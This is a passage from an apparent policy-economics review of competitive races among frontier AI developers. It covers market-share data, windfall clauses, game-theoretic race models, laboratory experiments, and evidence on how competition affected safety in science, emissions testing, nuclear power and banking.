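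Sales also shift quickly between developers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can switch between models by changing a line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue there halves within about 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 percent in its first year. Newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of the lost share.

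Their estimates can be compared with Gan's contest because both use the same kind of formula. At the recent pace of progress, a model one year ahead of an equally priced rival would outsell it on the marketplace by about 17 to 1. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by only 2.5. By this measure, Gan may have set the contest sensitivity too low. However, the extra sales last only as long as the lead, while Gan's winner keeps the prize.

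A developer's advantage lasts longer than any one model's. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a developer pulls ahead, it loses 40 to 50 percent of its capability lead in a year. But the revenue it gained does not measurably decline over that time, because customers move to its later models.

### Market shares, prices and switching

No single winner has emerged so far. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. Two equal firms would score 5,000, and five would score 2,000. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

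It is less clear how readily customers switch. In a survey of 237 users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82 percent had used two or more AI assistants in the previous six months. But Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the companies in their data used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing the work.

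Competition has lowered prices but has not made the best models cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 percent a year, almost entirely because new models offer more for the money; developers rarely cut the prices of existing models. Du found rapid price falls for cheap and mid-range models but no clear trend for flagship models.

Customers will also pay extra for a model they prefer. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured capability, yet Demirer and colleagues found that open models handled less than 30 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study made with OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use.

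This evidence suggests that developers are rewarded more for staying at the frontier than for reaching it first. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer that stopped releasing new models would lose almost 90 percent of its share within a year. The prize can therefore put strong pressure on developers even though none of them takes the whole market.

A common slowdown would relieve much of that pressure, but only if it covered every developer. If all developers of closed models stopped improving them while open models kept advancing at the frontier's recent pace, each closed developer would still lose about 40 percent of its share in a year.

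Fast development is not necessarily wasteful if we leave out the danger. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a developer improves its model, it takes from other developers only about three quarters of what customers gain without paying for it. They conclude that developers invest too little. Their calculation leaves out catastrophes, so the case for slowing down has to rest on the danger.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and its data exclude both large companies' private contracts and consumer products such as ChatGPT. Current sales also don't measure how much developers expect to gain from a future system that speeds up its own improvement, or from a market that tips towards one firm. If those hopes drive developers, the prize could be far larger than an estimate based on today's market.

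### Sharing the windfall

One way to shrink the prize is a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Developers would promise in advance to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to the *Racing to the Precipice* model, in the version where every team knows every team's capability, to test whether it would make a race safer.

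The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Each firm also has a "donation enmity", d, which measures how much it dislikes the money going to good causes. At d = 0 the firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it considers the donation as bad as a catastrophe. The clause changes two things:

value of a safe win = 1 − τd

new enmity between firms = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

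If the winner donates part of the prize, winning is worth less. The gap between winning and losing also shrinks, because winners and losers value the donated part equally. With less to gain from beating a rival, firms take more precautions.

For two firms with an enmity, e, of 0.5 and a maximum capability, µ, of 2, the risk of catastrophe without a clause is 23 percent and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. The table shows the results of adding a clause when d is 0.4.

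| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.578 |
| Half | 15% | 0.575 |
| All | 0% | 0.600 |

A partial pledge makes the race safer but leaves the firms slightly worse off. A full pledge makes them better off, because no firm then has a reason to cut corners on safety. With five firms, the risk without a clause is 45 percent and the expected payoff is 0.33. Firms would accept a full pledge with a d as high as 0.67, even though they would rather see a rival win than give the money away. Firms gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous.

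Firms could also sign a clause later, once they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 60 percent. With d at 0.4, a pledge of about 53 percent of the prize would let it choose complete safety and raise its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.79. A leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety without the clause would gain nothing from it and would refuse.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give up its winnings while its rivals keep theirs. But a winner with enough power might be able to ignore the courts and keep the money. The model also assumes a firm can give away the whole prize, which is true of profits but not of personal prestige or control over a powerful AI.

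In Gan's model, a similar promise would reduce π, the prize's share of the industry's value. If the winner gave away two thirds of its extra prize and the labs placed no value on the donation, π would fall from a half to a quarter. With the contest sensitivity unchanged, labs would cut research from 50 to 8 percent of compute, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent. The promise would reduce the risk less than making each lab bear its rivals' losses, but it wouldn't require anyone to estimate the harm or collect payment after a catastrophe.

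## Whether a close race, or knowing that it is close, raises the danger

The pressure a prize creates depends on how far apart the developers are. A developer that is level with its rival may win by going slightly faster, while one that is a year behind may give up or take a gamble it would otherwise refuse. Governments can change these gaps, for instance by restricting a laggard's access to chips, and can change what developers know about them by publishing tests of each model's capabilities.

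### When a small lead ends the race

In the patent races of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm that has spent five years on a problem is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than a firm that started today, so no firm is ever ahead. In the first model of *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's hazard rate of discovery instead rises with the time it has spent on research. The race is profitable for one firm, but not for two if both stay to the end.

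A firm that starts even a day earlier then keeps its rival out of the race. Both firms would lose money at first, and each would need a certain amount of experience before it was worth staying in. The earlier firm would reach that point first and never quit afterwards, so its rival would have to. The rival can foresee this, so it does better not to start, even though its chance of making the discovery first would be almost as good as the leader's.

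The follower keeps competing only if it has a chance to leap ahead. Luck can give it that chance when the research has several stages, because the follower may complete the first stage before the leader does. Secrecy can too, as in a second version of the model, where firms take one or two steps in each period and see each other's progress only when the period ends. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one.

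Suppose the prize is 100, taking one step costs 5 and taking two at once costs 15. The leader has three steps left and the follower has four. In equilibrium, the follower quits 89 percent of the time and takes two steps 11 percent of the time, hoping the leader takes only one. The leader takes two steps 57 percent of the time to avoid being caught. A follower two or more steps behind always quits. If the firms saw each other's progress twice as often, the follower would quit at half that distance.

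### A race in two stages

Extending the Lee-Wilde example from earlier sections to an invention that requires two successive discoveries shows how the gap affects speed. The prize is still 1, the discount rate is still 10 percent, and working at rate h still costs h²/2 a year.

| Discoveries still needed | Rate of each firm | Value of each firm's place |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.18 and 0.18 |
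| One and two | 0.47 and 0.25 | 0.53 and 0.05 |
| One and one | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

Each firm's rate equals what it would gain from its next discovery. In the second row, the leader's next discovery would win the prize, raising the value of its position from 0.53 to 1. The follower's next discovery would only bring it level, raising the value of its position from 0.05 to 0.30, so it works about half as hard. Once the firms are level with one discovery to go, each could move from a position worth 0.30 to a prize of 1, so both speed up sharply. If each firm in the second row had to pay 0.06 immediately to stay in the race, the follower would quit, because its position is worth only 0.05.

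Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a longer race: the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found it in a two-stage race. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, showed that when luck plays no part, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

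A more intense race is not necessarily more dangerous overall. Suppose each firm creates a catastrophe hazard of 0.2h² a year, as in the earlier example, and keeps to the rates in the table. The combined hazard is 0.19 a year when the firms are level in the last stage and 0.06 when one is ahead. But the level race ends much sooner, so the chance of a catastrophe before the invention is about 12 percent if the firms start level and 11 percent if one starts ahead.

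### When the laggard tries harder

Competitors who fall behind do not always ease off. In 1998 the biotechnology company Celera set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project sped up and brought its target date forward, but Celera, which had started behind, still finished a draft first. Doraszelski (2003) uses this case in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* to argue that multistage models fail to capture how laggards can keep pushing to catch up.

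In Doraszelski's model, both current research and accumulated knowledge raise a firm's chance of making the discovery. A firm with a large stock of knowledge may succeed soon even if it spends little, so it can cut back. The follower has less knowledge to rely on and spends more than the leader. For a given total of knowledge, the two firms together spend most when their stocks are unequal, whereas in multistage races they spend most when they are level.

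The result reverses early in the race if knowledge has increasing returns, meaning that each addition is worth more than the last. The follower then does less than the leader until it has built up enough knowledge. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research behind the next ones, which would be a case of increasing returns. If that loop is strong, frontier AI resembles a multistage race more than the race for the genome.

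Laboratory experiments on whether people compete harder in close races have given mixed results. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a wider gap did not bring the race close to monopoly. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) paired people at random and varied who started ahead and how far away the target was. Effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers, as the theory predicts. Neither experiment included an accident that could harm both players, so the results are evidence about how closeness affects speed, but not about how it affects care.

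### When the laggard gambles

A gap can change more than speed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that decide how much danger to accept at each point in a race. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, or it can deploy a version of the technology at or below its knowledge level. A version at its knowledge level is more likely to cause a disaster than one a level below. At level 3 the technology is completely safe.

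The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives each side −1. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, e measures the enmity between the sides, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The next table shows the model's results for values taken mostly from one of the paper's examples. An attempt at the limit of a player's knowledge causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, and an attempt one level below does so 1 percent of the time. In the unequal race, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In the tied race, both are at level 2.

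| Enmity | Laggard's chance of success per attempt | Risk of disaster, unequal race | Risk of disaster, tied race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 41% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

When enmity is 0.5, the laggard waits, and the small remaining risk comes mostly from the leader. At 0.9, the laggard accepts an 11 percent risk of disaster for a 3 percent chance of success, because the leader will probably win otherwise and losing is almost as bad as a disaster. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful at a 1 percent risk, so the tied race is much safer. In the last row, the laggard's technology is so unlikely to work that the risk is no longer worth taking.

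The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that badly wants to win and has technology just good enough to try. Stafford and colleagues find similar results with more than two players, and also when a disaster harms only the player that causes it.

In their model, a partial improvement in safety can also increase the overall risk. Suppose two tied players have an enmity of 0.3 and can use either their most powerful version or a weaker one with a 5 percent risk per attempt. If the powerful version has a 22 percent risk, both use the weaker one, and the overall risk is 8.7 percent. If safety research cuts the 22 percent to 20, both switch to the powerful version, and the overall risk rises to 21 percent. The powerful version's risk would have to fall to about 8 percent for the race to be as safe as it was before the research.

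Economists call this risk compensation, and it is less of a problem between bitter rivals. With an enmity of 0.6, the players would already be using the powerful version at a risk of 22 percent, so the same improvement would lower the overall risk from 23 to 21 percent.

### What rivals learn from disclosure

The players in that model always know who is ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when they do not. It keeps the three information cases of Armstrong and his co-authors but replaces the rule that the highest score always wins with a smooth contest, in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. A parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 multiplies a player's odds by about 1.2 if m is 2, 1.6 if m is 5 and 2.7 if m is 10. Dropping all precautions still adds 1 to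 a player's score.

If two players know that they are exactly level, each chooses a safety level of

s = 2 / (m × e),

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. Here e is enmity again. A player that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by m/4 times the cut, and in equilibrium this gain just offsets the extra risk of ruining its own victory. The table gives the risk of disaster when e is 0.9 and both players know the gap.

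| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

With disclosure, the players learn which row they are in. If they are far apart, they take more care, because the leader can be careful with little risk of losing and the laggard gains little from cutting corners. Players who learn that they are level cut their precautions, and cut them further when a small lead counts for more. But when a lead counts for little, as in the first column, level rivals have no reason to cut corners and only the laggard takes risks.

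Whether disclosure helps on average depends on which of these effects is larger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where capability varies between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6 and more dangerous above that.

This corrects the view of Armstrong and his co-authors that information adds danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that private knowledge is never safer than total ignorance, in which developers do not even know their own capability. But no developer is that ignorant, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge. The case for secrecy depends on a decisive contest, and even with a sharp cut-off, secrecy is not always safer. In the earlier table for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, public knowledge lowered the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

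The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the space race, which sped up after the public launch of Sputnik showed two close rivals where they stood. They chose both cases to illustrate the model, so neither tests it.

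Their basic model assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the loser's conduct matters just as much, each player gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, this change makes players who were already cutting corners reduce their safety by a further 45 percent. The version in which the loser's conduct matters is closer to the AI industry, because several frontier developers release models at the same time.

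### Why the models disagree about close races

A tied race can be much safer than an uneven one in Stafford and colleagues' model, but much more dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues'. The results differ mainly because the models assume different benefits from catching up. In the first, a laggard that catches up also learns to deploy its old capabilities more safely, and it can wait for a version that is completely safe. In the second, the only effect of greater capability is a better score, and being safer always slows a player down.

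A developer that catches up through its own research probably learns something about safety, but one that copies a leader's capabilities or buys more chips may not. So capability scores alone aren't enough to judge the danger of a narrowing gap. We also need to know whether the laggard's safety work has kept pace.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also pay a follower to stop. In the two-stage example, staying in the race is worth 0.05 to the follower, and its exit would raise the leader's value from 0.53 to 0.64, so any payment between 0.05 and 0.11 would leave both better off. But if the leader pays in full up front, the follower can take the money and keep racing. If the leader promises instalments instead, it has no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead to catch, so the follower won't accept the promise.

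Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the leader offer knowledge instead, regularly sharing other discoveries it has already tested if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. This sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops, so both sides have a reason to keep complying. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. Such a pact can work even if neither side can fully monitor the other.

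When the reward for winning is high, the pact requires a moderate gap between the leader and the laggard. A laggard that is nearly level won't stop because its chance of winning is too good, and a leader that is far ahead won't share anything because the laggard poses too little threat.

The model for the pact is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances also explain some of this restraint, and critics argue that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

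The same objection is stronger for AI, because the safe and dangerous parts of general-purpose models are harder to separate than reactors are from bombs. A pact between companies would also face the antitrust problems described earlier, since one competitor would agree to stay out of a market. The proposal therefore suits governments better than developers and works best for knowledge that improves safety more than capability.

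### Experiments on falling behind

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closest to testing whether laggards take more risks. They recruited 338 people online and had them play in pairs for at least five rounds. Whoever made more progress won 100 units of experimental currency, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose all earnings from the task. The probability of that loss was 10, 60 or 90 percent if the winner had chosen unsafe development in every round, and proportionally lower if in fewer rounds.

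Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. People did not choose unsafe development less often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

The rules may explain the first result. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that choice adds a 7 percent risk of losing everything under the 60 percent cap and 10 percent under the 90 percent cap, both small risks to take for a prize of 100.

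The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 83 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 65 percent. The effect of position was smaller and less certain. When both players had just played safe, being one step behind raised the odds by about 34 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. That estimate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices than that falling behind leads them to make unsafe choices.

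Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

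An audit of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a large gap between recalling the rules and keeping track of the race, the weakness mentioned earlier. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Changing the labels of the two options also changed its choices.

None of these experiments includes a shared catastrophe. In the game that people and models played, the winner loses its earnings after a setback but the rival keeps its own, so players who take risks endanger only themselves and there is no risk externality. The game can show whether competition leads people to accept more danger to themselves, but not whether they would endanger everyone else. A shared danger could make players more careful, because they would harm others too, or less careful, because a reckless rival might ruin them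 anyway.

The stakes were also small, and someone who gambles with a few dollars in an online study might act differently when risking a company or their own life. Players were not assigned to lead or trail but reached those positions through their own earlier choices, so differences between leaders and laggards may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. Kassab and Xie did vary the starting positions, but in a race without danger. An experiment that varied the starting gap and let one player's accident wipe out both players' earnings would test the theory much more directly.

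### Publishing evaluations and slowing a laggard

Leading developers would mostly learn from published capability tests that they are close, since recent leads have lasted only weeks. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that knowledge is dangerous if a small lead decides the race. A small lead does not decide it in today's market, where developers that release second still sell their models. For now, publishing evaluations seems more likely to prevent the kind of mistaken fear that drove the missile race than to make developers rush. This could change if developers came to believe that whoever first built a system able to improve itself would win.

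To hold back together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals also need to see each other's progress, including models they have not released, but they don't need an exact ranking. An evaluator could report whether a developer had passed a given danger threshold, and whether its safeguards met the matching standard, without revealing who was a few weeks ahead. That would provide most of the information restraint requires while giving close rivals less reason to speed up.

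Slowing a laggard can increase the danger. In the example based on Stafford and colleagues' model, slowing a bitter rival so that it falls from level to one step behind raises the risk of disaster from 7 to 41 percent. Weakening it further lowers the risk to 8 percent, but a government would have to know how much further to go, and the rival would pass through the most dangerous position on the way. Stafford and colleagues caution against managing the gap between competitors this way and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

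The danger is greatest when the competitor that is behind thinks losing would be almost as bad as a disaster. Hostile states are more likely to see it that way than most companies, which can usually survive in second place. Restricting a foreign rival's access to chips is therefore riskier in this respect than a commercial setback for a domestic developer. Such restrictions are safer if the rival can gain something by waiting, such as access to tested safety methods.

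## What competition has done to safety in other industries

People in the last section's laboratory races played for small sums and could harm only themselves. Scientists, garages, power companies and banks compete for much more, and economists have measured whether competition makes them less careful. Markets with many firms differ from those with few in many other ways, so the most useful studies compare competitors that face different amounts of rivalry but are otherwise alike.

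### A race to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually cannot see how far their rivals have got. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied these races using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. One of the scores, resolution, measures the level of detail the experiment captured, and researchers cannot manipulate it.

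Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would earn. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished these high-ranked structures more than two months sooner, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

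Hill and Stein controlled for protein complexity, since important proteins might be harder to work on, and the result hardly changed. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which the government funds to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists, so they have less reason to hurry. The quality of their structures fell less as a protein's importance rose, which suggests that competition was lowering the quality of other scientists' work.

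A more promising protein also offers a larger reward, so the archive data alone cannot be used to separate the effect of extra rivals from the effect of that reward. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive scientists believed a project to be. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks, though the experiment did not measure their actual behaviour.

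*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams in this field that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Competitors can therefore cut corners even when the loser keeps much of the reward, as developers do in the earlier examples with a shared prize.

The harm fell mainly on other researchers, who could see the quality scores and repeat the work. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, the equivalent of 19,000 to 55,000 repeat experiments at about $120,000 per structure. If an AI developer rushed and caused a catastrophe, nobody would have the chance to redo the work.

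The structural genomics groups resemble the cautious public developer that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend. The genomics groups show that a group with different goals can take more care over important projects. The study does not test whether such a group makes its rivals more careful.

### Customers who want a lenient test

In New York State, private garages test cars for excessive emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, but other people breathe the exhaust when a garage passes a car that should fail. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and may take years of repair business elsewhere.

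Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. After controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. At that rate, roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail passes instead. The first rival had about three times as large an effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

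Two comparisons suggest that the garages were competing through leniency. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when more garages operated nearby. Competition also had a larger effect where cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this resets some of the car's self-checks. Cars made before 2001 can pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars are allowed only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and barely changed the rate for newer cars.

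A test that was harder to cheat removed nearly all the effect of competition without reducing the number of garages. This is encouraging for AI regulation, provided someone can design safety tests that are equally hard for developers to game.

New garages responded about four times as strongly to each nearby rival as established ones did, but they started out stricter. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a new garage was more lenient than an established one only when it had five or more rivals nearby.

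The effects in New York are small, but most garages there already had competitors in the area. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where many towns had only one inspection company until the government let in another. Using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, they followed the same cars at the same stations before and after a rival arrived. They compared these towns with others where the number of companies stayed the same.

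A new competitor raised the pass rate on emissions tests from 90 to about 95 percent, roughly halving the share of cars that failed. The change began about six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted to be known for easy passes by then. Fine-particle pollution at nearby monitors rose by about 20 percent. Barahona and colleagues found no effect on traffic accidents, possibly because drivers who learned of a fault repaired it or drove more carefully even if their car had passed.

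Most of the damage came when a second company entered the market, and later entrants added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations already competed, they found almost no effect. A study of only crowded markets can therefore miss the largest change. In Polborn's model, the second competitor also matters more than later ones, although for different reasons.

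The Chilean evidence also shows rivals failing to restrain themselves when both would have done better by staying honest. Two stations in a town share a fixed number of drivers and may not charge more than a set price, so if both become lenient, neither gains customers overall and both risk losing their licences. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the advantage of seeing each other's moves, whereas a station presumably sees little of what happens inside its rival's building.

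Government agents already made unannounced visits to the inspection stations every week, so Barahona and colleagues recommend using an auction to choose a single company for each area. That works for inspections because companies compete for the contract by offering a low price. Frontier developers would compete for a monopoly by racing to build the strongest model, so promising the market to one winner could make the race worse.

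Their other proposal, assigning each driver to a station, may be more useful for AI. If developers could choose who audits their models, outside auditors would be in much the same position as the garages. A regulator could assign the auditors instead, so that an auditor would not lose business by reporting a problem.

### Nuclear plants under commercial pressure

Commercial pressure does not always make firms less careful. Until the late 1990s, most American nuclear plants belonged to utilities with local monopolies, and state regulators set electricity prices that covered the utilities' costs. When some states opened their electricity markets, utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

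Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, used records from 103 reactors to compare changes in safety at the transferred plants and at the others over the same period. The two groups had similar safety records beforehand. The second column of results adjusts for the transferred reactors running more of the time, which gave them more opportunity for accidents.

| Type of event | Change after transfer | Change for a given level of operation |
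|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

Workers' total radiation exposure also fell by an estimated 25 percent. The estimates in the first column are imprecise, but those for shutdowns and enforcement actions rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent. The study is Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014).

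Later work casts doubt on the improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems with the earlier data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The evidence that safety did not get much worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved.

The new owners had a strong financial reason to keep their plants well maintained. Hausman cites production costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power once a plant exists, and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. At a market price of 4.05 cents, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 in profit each day it is shut. The new owners had to bear that loss themselves, whereas regulated utilities could pass much of it on to customers. Much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns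 also prevents accidents, so the profit motive favoured safety.

Frontier developers have a similar incentive to prevent faults that would take their products offline. But the new plant owners were not in a race. Electricity is the same whoever produces it, and a reactor that runs for an extra week takes few sales from any other. Hausman's study covers firms that had gained more reason to earn a profit, so it doesn't show what happens when firms can win a prize by finishing a few weeks before a rival.

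The plants also operated under close supervision throughout. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors on site and can order an unsafe plant to close. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators set up their own inspection body because they realised that an accident at one plant could lead to all of them being closed. We cannot tell from the study how commercial pressure would have affected safety without this supervision.

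Owners would pay for only part of a nuclear disaster. Around 2010, private insurance and a shared industry fund would have covered about $12 billion of harm to outsiders, and the government was responsible for the rest. Shutdowns and fires reveal some of the risk of a disaster, but Hausman could not observe that risk directly.

Even a much longer record, of 20 years without a major accident, would provide very little evidence of whether the transfers had doubled the risk. If they had raised the chance of a major accident from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 per reactor each year, 50 reactors would still have an 82 percent chance of operating for 20 years without one, compared with 90 percent if the risk had not changed.

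### Banks with less to lose

Economists have debated the effect of competition on safety longest in banking. A bank that fails loses the profits it could have earned in later years, which economists call its charter value or franchise value. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) proposed that growing competition had reduced the value of American bank charters, and that this explained why serious problems appeared in the early 1980s after decades of calm. With less to lose, banks held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and made riskier investments. Deposit insurance let them do so without frightening away depositors.

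Suppose a bank can earn 5 for certain, or take a gamble that pays 12 half the time and otherwise ruins it. If its future profits are worth 10, playing safe is worth 15 and gambling is worth 11 on average. If competition cuts the value of its future profits to 1, playing safe is worth 6 and gambling 6.5, so the bank now prefers to gamble.

Keeley tested the idea on 85 large American bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986 and found that banks facing more competition held less capital and carried more risk. In Polborn's model, a similar effect makes extra rivals more dangerous when the prize is large.

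John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied that this account leaves out the borrowers. A business that pays a high interest rate has to take bigger risks to make any money. When competition brings interest rates down, borrowers can choose safer projects, so fewer default and their banks are safer.

Martínez-Miera and Repullo pointed out that lower rates also reduce what banks earn from the borrowers who do repay, and banks use that income to cover their losses. When the model includes both effects, the risk of bank failure generally falls at first as competition increases, then rises.

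Suppose a bank has no capital and competition lowers its loan rate twice, cutting its income from good loans from 10 to 6 and then to 2. Borrowers become safer as the rate falls, so the bank's losses in a bad year drop from 12 to 5 and then to 3. In a bad year, the bank would fail at the highest and lowest rates but survive at the middle one.

Boyd and De Nicolò's argument applies poorly to AI, because cheaper AI gives its users no obvious reason to be more careful with it. The point about income applies better, because thin profit margins also leave developers less money for safety.

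A nineteenth-century capital rule provides one of the clearest tests of how competition affects banks. In American towns with more than 6,000 people, a new national bank needed twice as much capital as in smaller towns. Towns just above and just below the line should have been similar in other respects, so comparing them isolates the effect of easier entry. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) found that where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew more. Those banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. The United States had no federal deposit insurance at the time, so insurance cannot be the only reason that competition makes banks take risks.

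In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) also isolated changes in competition that came from outside the individual bank. They found that stronger competition substantially increased risk, lowered profits and charter values, and pushed banks into less traditional and riskier services.

De Nicolò's findings in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* contradict Keeley's account. Among American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, those with a higher franchise value went on to hold less capital and face a greater risk of insolvency. However, the study compares banks of different value rather than the same banks before and after a change in competition.

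A recent OECD review cites a study of 45 countries in which crises were less likely where banks competed more. The review concludes that competition can support stability when regulators also enforce sound rules on risk. The World Bank's *Finding the sweet spot between bank rivalry and safety* favours moderate competition and warns that very thin margins may lead lenders to take excessive risks.

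The reviews do not establish whether competition raises or lowers risk, but the two studies that best isolate its effect both find that it raises risk. The findings that competition lowers risk also depend on regulators requiring banks to hold capital against their losses, and frontier AI developers face no comparable requirement to hold money against the harm they might cause.

### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

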